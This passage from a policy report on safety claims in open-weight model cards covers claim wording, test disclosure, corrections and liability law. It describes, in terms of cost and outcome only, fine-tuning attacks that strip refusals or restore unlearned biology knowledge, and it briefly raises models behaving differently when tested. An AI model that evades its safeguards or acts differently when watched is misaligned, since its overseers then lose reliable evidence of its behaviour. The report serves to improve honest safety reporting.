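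| "not recovered by these tests" | Several serious attempts to bring the knowledge back, compared with the same attempts on a model that never had it | Whether a different test would recover it |
| "removed these documents" | A model trained without them | Whether the model can produce similar content anyway |

A developer can combine these phrases. For example, "We filtered dangerous biology before training, and fine-tuning on unrelated text did not recover it" contains two claims, each with its own evidence. But the phrases are not interchangeable. "Trained to refuse" is true even if the training failed, so a developer should not use it in place of a refusal rate.

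"Removed" is the hardest of these words to justify. A developer can use it after training a new model without the chosen data, which Bogen and colleagues note researchers often call the "gold standard" of unlearning. A developer that organized the training in advance so that only part of it has to be redone can also write "removed", because these methods give exactly the same guarantee. In both cases the developer has removed documents, and an auditor could check the claim by searching a record of the training data.

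"We removed the knowledge" is a different claim, and the evidence has mostly gone against it. For example, when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model only on data it was supposed to retain, it regained most of its accuracy on dangerous biology. They advise researchers to be cautious about describing such methods as "forgetting" or "unlearning". If a model passed every test of this kind, its developer could write "not recovered by these tests". To write "removed", the developer would have to show that no trace of the knowledge remains in the weights, which none of the tests described so far can do.

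The claim that a model "cannot" do something covers every prompt, tool and change to the weights that anyone might try, but testers try only some of these. The claim can still be justified, mostly when it follows from the model's design. For example, a model that outputs only text cannot output a photograph. Even this is true only of the model as released, because somebody could connect an open-weight model to an image generator in an afternoon.

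"Safe" has a similar problem with scope, because it covers everything that people might do with a model's outputs.

The word also includes a judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable. Two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to accept the risk. The EU model report is better here because the company has to present its results and then justify accepting the risk. A developer could do the same in a model card by writing "we consider this risk acceptable because" and giving the reason.

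"Safer" is easier to support than "safe" if the developer names the measure and the model used for comparison. For example, anyone with the weights of both versions can repeat the comparison in "Version 1.2 refused more of these 1,000 requests than version 1.1."

### A sentence with slots

The following template is also a proposal. It has a slot for each thing a reader needs in order to judge a claim about a safeguard:

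"On [date], [tester] measured [property] in [exact version] under [conditions]. The score was [score] for the model as released and [worst score] after the most successful of [number] attempts by an attacker with [access, data and budget]. The safeguard changed [other abilities] by [amount]."

Here is a completed version for a fictional model, Plover 8B:

"In October 2026, an outside laboratory tested Plover 8B version 1.2 for knowledge of dangerous biology, using 1,000 four-option questions in English and no filter. The model answered 28% correctly as released. It answered 49% correctly after the most successful of 60 attempts by two engineers, who had the weights, unrelated public text and $200 of computing per attempt. The safeguard lowered the model's general-knowledge score from 66% to 63%."

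In a real card, this would be better as three sentences, but the slots matter more than the sentence structure. If a developer has nothing to put in a slot, it should write "not tested" rather than remove the slot, because readers rarely notice a missing item.

The version slot matters because versions of the same safeguard can behave differently, as TAR's did. Its developers released a second version of their biology model after finding that biology text had contaminated the data the model was supposed to retain. Qi and colleagues gave both versions harmless biology questions and used another language model to score how unnatural the answers were. The original model scored 3.8, the first TAR version 5.0 and the second 16.4, so the second was much worse at ordinary biology. But the second version fulfilled 32% of harmful requests on one test, compared with 58% for the first. A card that named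 only "TAR" could therefore overstate or understate the side effects.

The number of attempts is more informative if the developer sets it before starting, because otherwise the developer can stop as soon as the results look good. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend setting the number in advance and tying each result to a locked version of the model. They record both how well a defense worked and how much less useful it made the model, which is why the template has its last slot.

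A safety claim should describe capability, robustness and disclosure in separate sentences. Ulurmak and Kurban advise against combining the three into a single safety score. With a single score, a developer could offset a failed tampering test with a well-written use policy.

### Four overstated sentences, rewritten

Suppose that Plover's developer puts four sentences about safety in its launch post. The sentences, like the company and all the figures, are fictional.

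The first is about erasure: "We have permanently erased bioweapons knowledge from Plover." In fact the company applied an unlearning method and commissioned the test described above. "Permanently" has no support, since the laboratory spent only $200 on each attempt. "Erased" is wrong, because training on unrelated text brought back more than half of the lost score. The company could write:

"Unlearning lowered Plover's score on 1,000 questions about dangerous biology from 64% to 28%. Guessing would score 25%. In the worst of 60 attempts, fine-tuning on unrelated text raised the score back up to 49%."

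The second sentence is "Plover is fully aligned with human values." The company had trained the model on ratings from 400 contractors in two countries, who followed a policy that the company wrote. Those 400 people are the only humans whose values were involved, and they were partly applying someone else's. A more accurate version would be:

"We trained Plover on ratings from 400 contractors who followed our content policy. Without a filter, it refused 291 of 300 direct harmful requests in English and 18 of 200 harmless ones. We did not test whether it behaves differently when it detects a test."

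The third is about tamper resistance: "Plover's safeguards are tamper-proof, even against experts." This one has some truth in it, because most of the company's attacks failed. A fair rewrite should keep that result and add the others:

"Two of our engineers made 45 attempts to remove Plover's refusals by fine-tuning, spending up to $200 on computing per attempt. In 41 attempts, the model still refused at least 90% of harmful requests. In the worst attempt, it fulfilled 58% of harmful requests, up from 3% as released. We tried no other kinds of modification. The safeguard lowered Plover's mathematics score from 71% to 66%."

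An official can use these figures to estimate the cost of an attack. Four of 45 attempts, or about one in 11, got past the 90% mark. An attacker who kept trying would therefore spend around $2,250 on average to succeed, which would deter a casual attacker but not a criminal group.

The last sentence is "Even if modified, Plover poses no meaningful risk." The company had retrained the model to be more dangerous and compared it with a competitor, but only in one field. It could write:

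"In October 2026 we trained Plover to stop refusing and to do as well as possible at biology, using $50,000 of computing. It then scored 52% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The best open-weight model available that month scored 49% after the same training. Before the test, we decided not to publish Plover if it scored above 60%, the average for science undergraduates. We did not test its hacking abilities."

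Some readers may think 60% is too high a threshold, and this version lets them say so.

Some hedging commits a company to nothing, as in "Plover's safeguards may not be effective in all circumstances". None of the rewrites uses the word "may". Each qualification in them is either a number or a named thing that the company did not test, and an outside laboratory could show that any of the numbers is wrong. Developers can check a safety claim by trying to describe a result that would contradict it. If they can't, the sentence needs rewriting. This check is similar to STREAM's criterion that a report should state what would falsify its conclusions.

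A claim can also be so precise that it tells readers nothing useful. "Plover refused all 12 requests on our list" may be true, but it doesn't explain what the refusals show about the threat. STREAM therefore has developers explain why a test is a suitable measure of the threat. Similarly, the first recommendation in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), is to state the purpose of an evaluation and the uses it is meant to inform. Readers would be much less impressed by the 12 refusals if they knew the test was meant to find out whether Plover can help someone make a weapon.

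### The same scope in the headline and the card

Hardly anyone reads long caveats, so the public can be badly misinformed even when a model card is perfectly qualified. Chae and colleagues acknowledge research showing that mandatory disclosures, such as nutrition labels and privacy notices, often fail to inform people and can crowd out more useful information. They reply that model cards' readers are more technical than those of food labels. This is a fair answer for model cards but not for launch posts, which journalists and officials read.

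AISI advises evaluators to make their headline findings understandable to non-specialists without leaving technical detail out of the report. For a safety claim, that means choosing the one limitation to state wherever the claim appears. It should be the limitation most likely to change a reader's decision. For open-weight models, it will usually concern how the model behaves after someone modifies the weights.

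Plover's headline could be "Plover refuses 97% of direct harmful requests, but retraining can weaken its refusals". The technical report's abstract could add the worst result and the cost, and the model card could contain everything. All three would have the same scope, even though the headline is only 13 words.

A shorter version of a safety claim can leave out detail, but it shouldn't claim more than the longer one. A developer can check this by looking for a finding that would contradict the headline but not the card. "Plover refuses harmful requests" fails this check because one successful jailbreak would contradict it but not the card's 97% figure. The abstract of the Harry Potter paper would also have failed.

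STREAM gives no credit for information that appears only in another document, and the same rule would suit model cards. If the worst result is on page 60 of a technical report, the model card should repeat it.

### Publishing the tests that went badly

Suppose a worthless safeguard has a one in ten chance of looking good in any single test. A developer that runs seven independent tests has a 52% chance of getting at least one favorable result (1 − 0.9^7). If it publishes only its favorable results, the safeguard will appear to work. Readers need to know how many tests the developer ran, including those it abandoned and those the safeguard failed.

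McCaslin and colleagues point to other industries where selective evidence did serious damage. For example, they say the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years while patients continued to take it. The EU model report includes all evaluation results relevant to understanding the most serious risks. STREAM adds two items that companies rarely volunteer, how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they had any notable disagreements about them.

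A developer can lose customers by being candid. If Plover's card reports that retraining raised harmful answers to 58%, and a competitor calls its model "tamper-proof" without testing it, many buyers will choose the competitor.

A common format would help, since "not tested" on the competitor's card would then appear in the same place as Plover's 58%. Outsiders can also compare documents themselves. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three companies' reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, which did not exist when the companies wrote them. Chae and colleagues suggest that hosting sites could reward thorough documentation with badges, better search placement and leaderboards that include safety.

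None of this has much of a track record. Chae and colleagues themselves list both incentives and the measurement of results among the open questions. For now, a candid developer probably loses some business to developers who make bolder claims. Large buyers are best placed to change that by refusing to consider a model whose card lacks a worst-case result.

Another objection is that disclosure burdens small developers the most. The writing takes fairly little effort. McCaslin and colleagues drafted sample answers for their standard and found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. Testing is the expensive part. Sixty attempts at $200 each cost $12,000, which is trivial for a large company but could be a student's entire research budget.

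The Code of Practice lets smaller companies give less detail in their model reports. For claims in a model card, it would be better to let small developers claim less. A student who releases a model can write, "We trained this model to refuse harmful requests. We did not test how often it refuses, or whether its refusals survive fine-tuning." This statement is accurate and requires no further testing. A student who wants to claim tamper resistance needs to test for it, as a large company would.

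Test details may also help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving hazardous details only to an independent body, which then adds its own statement to the report. They also accept sample questions with the dangerous parts blacked out. For a tampering test, readers can usually judge the claim from the general type of attack, its cost and its worst result. An attacker would want the exact settings and data, but most readers don't need them.

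Even the cost figure alone, as in "$200 of fine-tuning defeats this safeguard", might encourage an attacker who had assumed it would take $20,000. But anyone with the weights can find out the cost privately, while a hospital or ministry considering the model probably won't run the attack. Withholding the figure would therefore mislead the people who rely on the safeguard more than the people who want to break it.

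Security researchers often give a company time to fix a flaw before they publish it. Under the Code of Practice, companies normally cannot delay publication of an independent evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days. A delay is less useful for open weights, which the developer cannot recall, but it still gives businesses that use the model time to add filters or switch models.

### Corrections and re-testing

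Sooner or later, someone will beat the worst result on the card. If the new attack falls within the threat model that the developer stated, the claim was wrong and needs a correction. Plover's card could say:

"Correction, March 3, 2027: An outside team raised Plover 1.2's score on our dangerous biology questions to 61%, using unrelated text and about $90 of computing. We had reported 49% as the worst result for up to $200."

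If the team had spent $20,000, the original claim would still be accurate, and the company could add the finding as a note. Readers will want to know about the finding either way, but calling it a correction would discourage developers from stating a limited threat model.

A correction should appear next to the original claim, which should stay visible so that people who relied on it can see what changed. An updated EU model report includes a changelog with the date, the new version number and the reason for each change. EvalEval, a project that collects AI evaluation results on a public website, invites readers to report wrong or missing numbers with a source, and keeps a versioned record of its corrections. Developers could easily adopt both practices in their model cards.

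A developer should also correct every other place where it made the claim. TAR's developers were right to weaken the claim in their abstract, but a short, dated note explaining the change would have helped anyone who had saved the first version to notice it.

Developers can't rely on outsiders to find problems, because few models attract much outside testing. The Code of Practice lists grounds for updating a model report, including serious incidents, changes in how people use the model and major improvements in evaluation methods. Under the Code, companies also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, its tendencies and what it can do with its tools and environment have all stayed the same. A developer of an open-weight model might claim this exemption permanently, since the published file never changes. But attacks on the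 model do change, so improvements in evaluation methods matter more as a reason to update the reports on these models.

A promise to re-test "when appropriate" would be too vague to enforce. The trigger should be an event that outsiders can verify, with a fixed date in case nothing happens. For example:

"We will repeat these tests within 60 days if anyone publishes an attack that beats our worst result within the same budget, and by October 2027 in any case. These results expire after that date unless we have updated them."

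The card designed by Chae and colleagues has fields for the last update and the next scheduled review. An expiry date goes further, because the claim lapses without anyone having to act, even if the developer goes out of business or loses interest.

### Derivative models

When someone fine-tunes, merges or compresses Plover and uploads the result, it is easiest to copy the original model card. The new page then lists a refusal rate for a model that nobody has tested.

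Chae and colleagues' safety card applies only to the release it describes. Makers of derivative models may refer to the original card but not copy it word for word. They should at least spot-check the most important safety behavior after any fine-tuning, and they should do a new evaluation after merging, distillation or new alignment training. The proposed revision of the Apache license, a widely used open-source license, by Chae and colleagues would also require anyone who distributes a modified model to state prominently in its card that they changed it.

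Some safety claims hold up better than others when someone modifies the model. "Plover's developer filtered these documents before training" remains true of Plover whatever anyone does to a copy. A derivative's card can repeat the claim if it names Plover and describes the new training data, which might include the documents the filter removed. "Refused 291 of 300 harmful requests" describes the behavior of one set of weights, so it is little evidence of how a derivative behaves, even one further trained only on cooking recipes.

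Most people who upload derivative models are not companies, and many will never run a safety test. They could still write a short, honest card: "Modified from Plover 8B version 1.2. We have not re-tested its safety." Hosting sites could add this notice automatically when an uploader names a base model and reports no new tests. Chae and colleagues suggest developing related tools, including machine-readable cards, digital signatures and systems that preserve information about a model's origins through each modification. Similar tools could also pass on corrections, so that someone using a compressed copy of a fine-tuned copy of Plover would learn that the original's worst result had risen from 49% to 61%.

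The original developer should not describe a whole "family" of models as tested if it tested only one of them. This also applies to compressed versions that the developer publishes itself.

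## Who is responsible when a claim is overstated

An outside team that raises Plover's score on dangerous biology from 49% to 61% has shown that the developer's claim was false. This doesn't show that the developer did anything wrong, since honest teams also make claims that later fail. A dishonest team may avoid being refuted because nobody tests its claim.

### Four kinds of overstatement

Suppose a model card states that a safeguard withstood every attack, and outside researchers then defeat it. There are at least four possible explanations.

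| Kind | What happened | What would show it | Fair response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful claim, overtaken | The developer tested well and stated the limits, then someone found a better attack | Dated test records and a new kind of attack | A dated correction |
| Careless claim | The developer skipped a cheap, well-known check or wrote more than its results supported | A gap between the tests and the wording | A correction and the missing tests |
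| Knowingly misleading claim | The developer had a contrary result and left it out | Internal results or messages | Withdrawal, notice to everyone who relied on the claim, and possibly a penalty |
| Sound claim, exaggerated by others | Someone's summary dropped the limits | The two texts side by side | A correction by whoever wrote the summary |

The standard for a careful claim changes over time. In December 2024, Qi and colleagues showed that shuffling the training examples could be enough to make a failed attack succeed. Anyone who has since claimed tamper resistance based on one run per attack had public warning that a single run can mislead.

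It also depends on cost. A traditional test in US negligence law, named after the judge Learned Hand, treats it as careless to omit a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. At the illustrative price of $14 a run, repeating an attack four more times costs $56. If the attack works 30% of the time, at least one of the four runs will succeed with a probability of 1 − 0.7^4, or 76%. A company with a product on the market would struggle to explain why it saved the $56.

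Outsiders can rarely prove that a developer misled people knowingly, because the evidence is in the developer's own files. Selective reporting is closer to deception than to carelessness. A developer that runs seven tests and publishes only the one good result has printed true numbers, but it knows that they give a false impression.

Exaggeration is much easier to find in what others write about a method than in what its developers write. The policy essay *Investing in Robust Safety Mechanisms is critical for reducing Systemic Risks* cites TAR as a method that keeps refusal scores "high post-attack", but in the TAR paper, most harmful prompts succeeded after tampering. A summary by the software company PromptLayer credits TAR with "withstanding thousands of simulated attacks", but the developers tested it against 28. The paper does report thousands of training steps, which PromptLayer may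 have mistaken for attacks.

TAR's developers did not write either sentence. But they wrote in their abstract that the method "greatly improves tamper-resistance", and they did not distinguish the weapons safeguard, which did fairly well in their tests, from the refusal safeguard, which did not. Someone who read only the abstract could easily have made the essay's mistake.

### Why a broken claim does not prove fault

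In their first abstract, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that TAR resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues largely removed it in 1,000. Someone who knew only these two facts might suspect TAR's developers of hiding something.

The TAR paper reported the attacks that worked best against its safeguard. Its analysis section stated that TAR was not robust to a type of fine-tuning that needs less compute, and identified the two attacks that used it. The researchers also published the weights, which allowed other people to re-test the safeguard within months. The paper's limitations appendix warned that tamper resistance "can eventually be circumvented" and should only supplement other protections.

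The safeguard developers' response to the re-test also counts in their favor. They found that widely used software had been overriding their random seeds, which determine how the examples are shuffled. Their tests had therefore used only shuffling orders they had also used in training the safeguard, which probably made the tests too easy. They fixed the problem, ran each attack three times and reported that the safeguard held consistently for 500 steps but that results varied at 1,000. Qi and colleagues used the second version of the model by default because its developers had asked them to.

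The original abstract is harder to defend. It made no exception for attacks that needed fewer resources, so the paper's own results contradicted it. TAR therefore combines two kinds of overstatement. Its tests were serious, but later work superseded them, while the abstract's claim, which is what most people read, was careless from the start. Tamirisa and colleagues later narrowed the claim.

### Three questions for sharing responsibility

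Several people usually handle a claim before it misleads anyone. One way to divide the responsibility is by who made the claim, who could have checked it and who could correct it.

| Role | Statement it makes | What it could check | What it could correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Model card, launch post | Nearly everything, including unpublished results | Its own pages, but not downloaded copies |
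| Paper authors | Paper and abstract | Their method on the models they used | The paper and its code page |
| Reviewers | Usually nothing public | Whether the abstract matches the results | The draft, before publication |
| Outside evaluators | Their findings | Whatever their access and contract allow | Their report, and misuse of their name |
| Hosting sites | Labels, badges, search rankings | Whether a card gives evidence at all | The page, by adding a notice or removing it |
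| Makers of derivative models | A new or copied card | The altered weights | Their own card |
| Deployers | Promises to customers | The model inside their product | Their product |
| Press | Headline and article | The original document | The article |

Whoever makes a claim is primarily responsible for it, even if it came from somebody else. A developer that copies "tamper-resistant" from a paper into its model card is making a claim about its own model, and remains responsible for that claim even if it cites the paper.

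How much someone could have checked depends on their access, money and time. Reviewers can compare an abstract with the tables in an afternoon, but few could repeat weeks of training. It would be fair to blame a reviewer for missing that the results of two reported attacks contradict the abstract, but not for missing a fault in the data-loading software.

Outside evaluators are responsible for their own findings, and sometimes only they can correct a developer's account of those findings. If a company writes "independently tested for safety" when an evaluator reviewed only the company's method, readers cannot tell that the claim is overstated, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent the evaluator from objecting. Evaluators should therefore insist on a contract that lets them publicly correct any misdescription of their work.

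Makers of derivative models may be the only people who know what they changed. If they copy the original model card, they are making every claim in it about a different set of weights.

Deployers, the businesses that put a model into a product, usually see less of the test data than the developer does, but they control how people use the model. After the Financial Times and Alice removed the refusals from Llama 3.3, the law firm Akerman advised its clients in 2026 that an organization's own rules and controls, rather than the model's safety training, are the main protection for any model it runs itself. Akerman suggested asking whether anyone could alter the weights on their machines and whether their contracts with suppliers cover altered models. A deployer can answer both questions without expertise in machine learning.

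Journalists and other commentators can exaggerate a safeguard's weakness as well as its strength. Akerman's alert states that a model altered in this way "will comply with any request". But according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), one person who uploaded an altered copy of GLM-5.3 reports that it still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. The wording "will comply with most requests" would have been just as useful to Akerman's clients.

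### A safeguard adopted, relied on and broken

In this fictional case, a university team publishes a safeguard that suppresses a model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry. In its paper, the team calls the safeguard "tamper-resistant" and reports that two of 20 attacks succeeded. Each attack ran for 500 steps on a model with 8 billion parameters.

Plover's developer applies the method to a new model with 30 billion parameters but runs no attacks of its own. The model card reads, "Plover 30B has tamper-resistant safeguards against chemical misuse", and links to the paper.

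A company that sells a chemistry tutor to schools chooses Plover 30B because of that sentence. It fine-tunes the model on its textbooks for 2,000 steps and installs it on school laptops without a filter. In March an outside team breaks the safeguard in the original Plover 30B for $90 and publishes the result. In May a pupil gets instructions for making a toxic gas from the tutor, and two classmates need hospital treatment. Plover's developer corrects the model card in June.

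The tutor company's own fine-tuning had weakened the safeguard. The outside team's attack did not cause the accident, because the pupil never used an attacked model, but the March result was still a warning that the safeguard was fragile.

Plover's developer is probably most responsible for the overstatement. It made an unlimited claim about a model the researchers had never tested, though it could have repeated all 20 attacks for a small part of its training budget. From March, it also knew the claim was wrong. If it had corrected the card that month, the tutor company might have added a filter in April.

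The tutor company bears much of the responsibility for the product. It made a derivative model, so the Plover card no longer described what it was selling. A few hundred test questions would probably have revealed the problem. The company's reliance on the card is understandable, since "tamper-resistant" suggests that a safeguard survives further training, but that excuse is weaker for a company selling to schools than for a hobbyist.

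The researchers have a smaller share of the responsibility. They could have chosen a narrower word, and they should have added a note to their code page in March. The hosting site could have put a notice on Plover's page the same week, but someone would have had to report the problem.

Small changes to the facts would alter this division of responsibility. If Plover's developer had run the attacks in January, seen them succeed and still published the sentence, it would have knowingly misled people, and the tutor company's trust would be easier to excuse. If the developer had written "We have not tested this safeguard after fine-tuning" in the card, most of the responsibility would move to the tutor company. And if the researchers had left their two successful attacks out of the paper, they would have misled later readers.

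### Hugging Face and models without safeguards

Hugging Face hosts most of the model cards discussed here, along with thousands of models that people have altered so that they no longer refuse requests. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 more than 6,500 models on the site had tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. That count covers three tags, so it is not strictly comparable with the figure of more than 6,000 for a single method in the NPR story carried by WNYC.

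The site's content policy deals mainly with what an upload is for. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, a record of the policy as of May 2026, reproduces a clause that restricts content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. A model that answers everything can write malicious code, but its maker may not have designed it for that. The clause does not cover the accuracy of model cards.

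Uploaders must also take steps to reduce the risk of misuse before they upload anything that people could use to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts, and users can complain about its decisions. Hugging Face can also act case by case against models outside the listed categories, though ConductAtlas notes that the policy gives no criteria or process for doing so. It could therefore act on a dangerously misleading model card under its existing rules.

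Hugging Face's enforcement has been uneven. In early October 2026, it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another altered GLM-5.3, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. A different uploader's version, described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", was also still available. Hugging Face did not answer his questions about why it had removed one and not the others.

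The same pattern appears with image tools. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reports that Hugging Face removed some deepfake pornography tools after press investigations, but many others remained. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, describes a European watchdog's tests in which seven of nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman when plainly asked.

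If Hugging Face removes models because their uploaders admit to a dangerous purpose on the model card, uploaders will learn to write vaguer cards. The models will be just as dangerous, and a business that downloads one by mistake will have less warning. A card with the line "refuses 7.5% of harmful requests" is more informative than many cards for ordinary models.

Deciding what to remove is difficult even in principle. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, point out that AI systems can both contain content and serve as open-ended tools. A site can judge a video by watching it, but much of what a model will do depends on what people ask it. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that distributing altered models on a mass scale is different. Andrew Arditi,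 whose research helped make it possible to remove refusals, said he felt "a bit torn".

Hugging Face would find it easier to set rules for model cards than to decide which models are dangerous. If a card uses words such as "tamper-resistant" or "erased", Hugging Face could require the developer to fill in a field with the worst test result, or else display "no evidence given" on the card. It could let researchers attach a refutation to the page and let the developer reply. It could also keep every past version of a card, so that nobody could quietly delete a claim that had failed.

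Checking the model cards is feasible despite their number. The site had more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, according to *Beyond the Binary*. If 1% of their cards used such words and each took an hour to check, the work would take 2,000 hours, or about a year for one employee. The 1% is a guess, but a company of this kind could afford the work even at 5%. Starting with the 500 most popular models would take a few months.

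These checks would show only that a model card offers evidence. Hugging Face cannot repeat the tests, so it should avoid any badge that implies it has. Stokel-Walker reports that Nvidia, which publishes its own open-weight models, has bought Hugging Face. The site would therefore be applying the rules to its owner's cards, and an outside panel could handle disputes about those.

Hugging Face has acknowledged "the responsibility that comes with potentially amplifying harm". Search rankings and download buttons amplify claims, so that responsibility could reasonably extend to misleading model cards.

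### Whether the blame belongs to whoever changes the model

Many people in the open-model community think that the person who modifies or misuses a model is responsible. The developer of a popular tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that the tool just "turns a model into an answering machine". GitHub, which hosts the tool, permits code that could be misused because it "provides a net benefit to the security community" (quoted in Akerman). On this view, a developer that publishes weights is like a publisher of chemistry textbooks. The publisher can't see what readers do, most readers do nothing harmful, and those who commit crimes are responsible for them.

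If developers had to pay for everything anyone did with a modified copy, only very large companies could afford to publish weights, and even they might choose not to.

The opposing view is that a developer should answer for modifications it could foresee. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that general US law requires AI developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. If criminals can easily adapt a model to do critical damage, its developer might be breaching that duty unintentionally. They had some interest in this conclusion because they were offering a method to help with the problem, but the reasoning is ordinary negligence law.

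Developers can now foresee that people will alter their open-weight models. According to Akerman, the creator of the removal tool says that people have used it to make more than 3,500 altered models with 13 million downloads in total. He also says that he removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. The download figure is his own and may include many automated downloads.

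The two views conflict less over safety claims than over misuse. A person who strips a model's refusals and commits a crime did not rely on the model card and probably never read it. The overstated claim does damage when other people rely on it, for example when a school supplier does without a filter or an official decides not to object to the release. The developer can be responsible for that damage even if the criminal is wholly responsible for the crime. The easier it is to foresee that people will modify the model, the worse it is to publish a safety claim that ignores modification.

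A developer's lawyers might object to stating in a model card that anyone can remove the refusals in minutes, because a court could treat the sentence as proof that the developer foresaw the harm. That is a real reason to leave it out, but a claimant hardly needs the card when newspapers have reported the same thing. A developer that said nothing, or said the opposite, would probably look worse.

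### Which laws reach a model card

No major law was written with overstated model cards in mind. Four come close, from the EU, California and the US federal government.

The EU AI Act began to apply to general-purpose models on August 2, 2025. Article 53 requires developers to prepare technical documentation for the authorities and to tell companies that build on a model about its capabilities and limits. Chae and colleagues explain that Article 53(2) generally exempts open-weight models from the second duty if the license is free and open-source and the developer publishes information about the model's architecture and use. The exemption also covers the documentation for the authorities, but not the duties to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of the training data.

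A model card often supplies the information that a developer must publish to qualify for the exemption. That information concerns architecture and use, so an inflated safety claim in the same card would presumably not affect whether the developer qualifies. A developer that adds restrictions to its license, however, may lose the exemption and take on more duties than one that adds none.

Models with "systemic risk" do not get the exemption. The Act presumes that a model has this status if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For Plover 8B, trained on an assumed 15 trillion tokens, that gives

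6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23

which is about a fourteenth of the threshold. For a model above it, the European Commission can demand documents and fine a developer that supplies misleading information, under powers scheduled to begin in August 2026. Those powers concern what the developer tells the authorities. An overstatement in a public card would matter mainly as a sign that the official documents might contain it too.

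California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, prohibits developers of the largest models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Because both conditions must be met, the exemption protects a careful claim that later work contradicts, but not a careless claim made in good faith.

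But the law covers few models and few kinds of claim. It applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its fines, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. Chae and colleagues concluded that most open-weight models fall outside the law, because only a few known models, all closed, had reached or were expected to pass the threshold. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The law could therefore cover a false claim about a model's resistance to misuse for biological weapons, but it would not cover a false refusal rate for abusive messages.

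The US Federal Trade Commission has the broadest reach, because it can act against deceptive commercial claims about any product. It expects companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. It doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone, so it can also act against careless claims.

The FTC has already used this power against claims about AI. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text. In an earlier case, it alleged that IntelliVision had no adequate evidence that its face-recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. It also alleged that the company had trained the software on the faces of about 100,000 people, not the millions it claimed.

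The reasoning in both cases would easily apply to a model card, though neither case was about one. "Tamper-proof, even against experts" is a factual claim about performance, and a company that publishes it to win customers needs evidence for it. The FTC would have a harder time challenging a student's free release or a university's paper, because its authority covers commercial activity and generally excludes non-profits.

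The new EU Product Liability Directive, which covers compensation for injured people, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not careless. Courts deciding whether a product is defective consider how the manufacturer presented it, so a model card that overstates safety could raise the level of safety that people were entitled to expect. The directive applies, through national laws, to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, so no court had used it against a model card by early December.

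The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who uploads a model is probably safe from claims. If a company builds that model into a product, the injured person can claim against the company. It is less clear whether a business is engaged in a commercial activity when it gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services, and courts will have to decide.

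If the school case had happened in the EU under the new rules, the two injured pupils could probably claim against the tutor company. They might also have a claim against Plover's developer if it supplied the model commercially, although a company that substantially modifies a product can count as the manufacturer. The tutor company could not use the Directive to recover its own lost sales.

| Law | When it could reach an overstated card | What it usually misses |
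|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A systemic-risk developer repeats the claim in its official documentation | Smaller models under free and open-source licenses |
| California SB 53 | The claim is about catastrophic risk from one of the largest models | Most open-weight models, and ordinary harms |
| FTC rules on deception | A company uses the claim to promote a product without adequate evidence | Non-commercial releases and academic papers |
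| EU Product Liability Directive | The product injures someone who was entitled to expect more safety | Non-commercial free software, and purely financial losses |

The FTC cases are the nearest thing to a precedent. Chae and colleagues cite no use of the AI Act or SB 53 against a model card. For now, a business harmed by an overstated claim in a model card would probably have to rely on its contract or on ordinary negligence law, and the license will affect both.

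### What licenses and use policies can do

A license gives people permission to use a model and usually limits the developer's liability to them. Developers sometimes present licenses and use policies as safety measures, which can itself be an overstatement.

Of the 500 popular models that Chae and colleagues studied, 61.4% had permissive open-source licenses such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which let people use a model for any purpose. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache 2.0 grants rights too broadly for a separate policy to restrict them. Alibaba published a usage policy for its Qwen models but released most of them under Apache 2.0, so it is doubtful whether the policy binds anyone.

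A use policy can also be hard to enforce if users had no notice of it. A copyright license can take effect without the user's agreement because it only grants permission, but a use policy imposes obligations, so users normally have to accept it or at least know about it. US courts have generally been skeptical of terms that a website merely links to, and a policy that the model card never mentions is even harder to enforce.

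Some developers build the restrictions into a custom license. Meta's license for Llama 4 ends if the user breaks its use policy, and DeepSeek's agreement allows the company to restrict usage. This gives the restrictions a stronger legal basis, but the developer still has to find out about a violation. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which their license explicitly prohibited. Whether copyright protects model weights is also unsettled. If it doesn't, a license based on copyright may give the developer little to enforce.

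A developer can write in a model card that its license prohibits use in weapons, but not that the license prevents such use. Chae and colleagues accept that enforcement will often fail, and want use policies to work partly as shared standards of conduct. They suggest that hosting sites make users acknowledge safety information before downloading a model, and remove any models that people repeatedly misuse.

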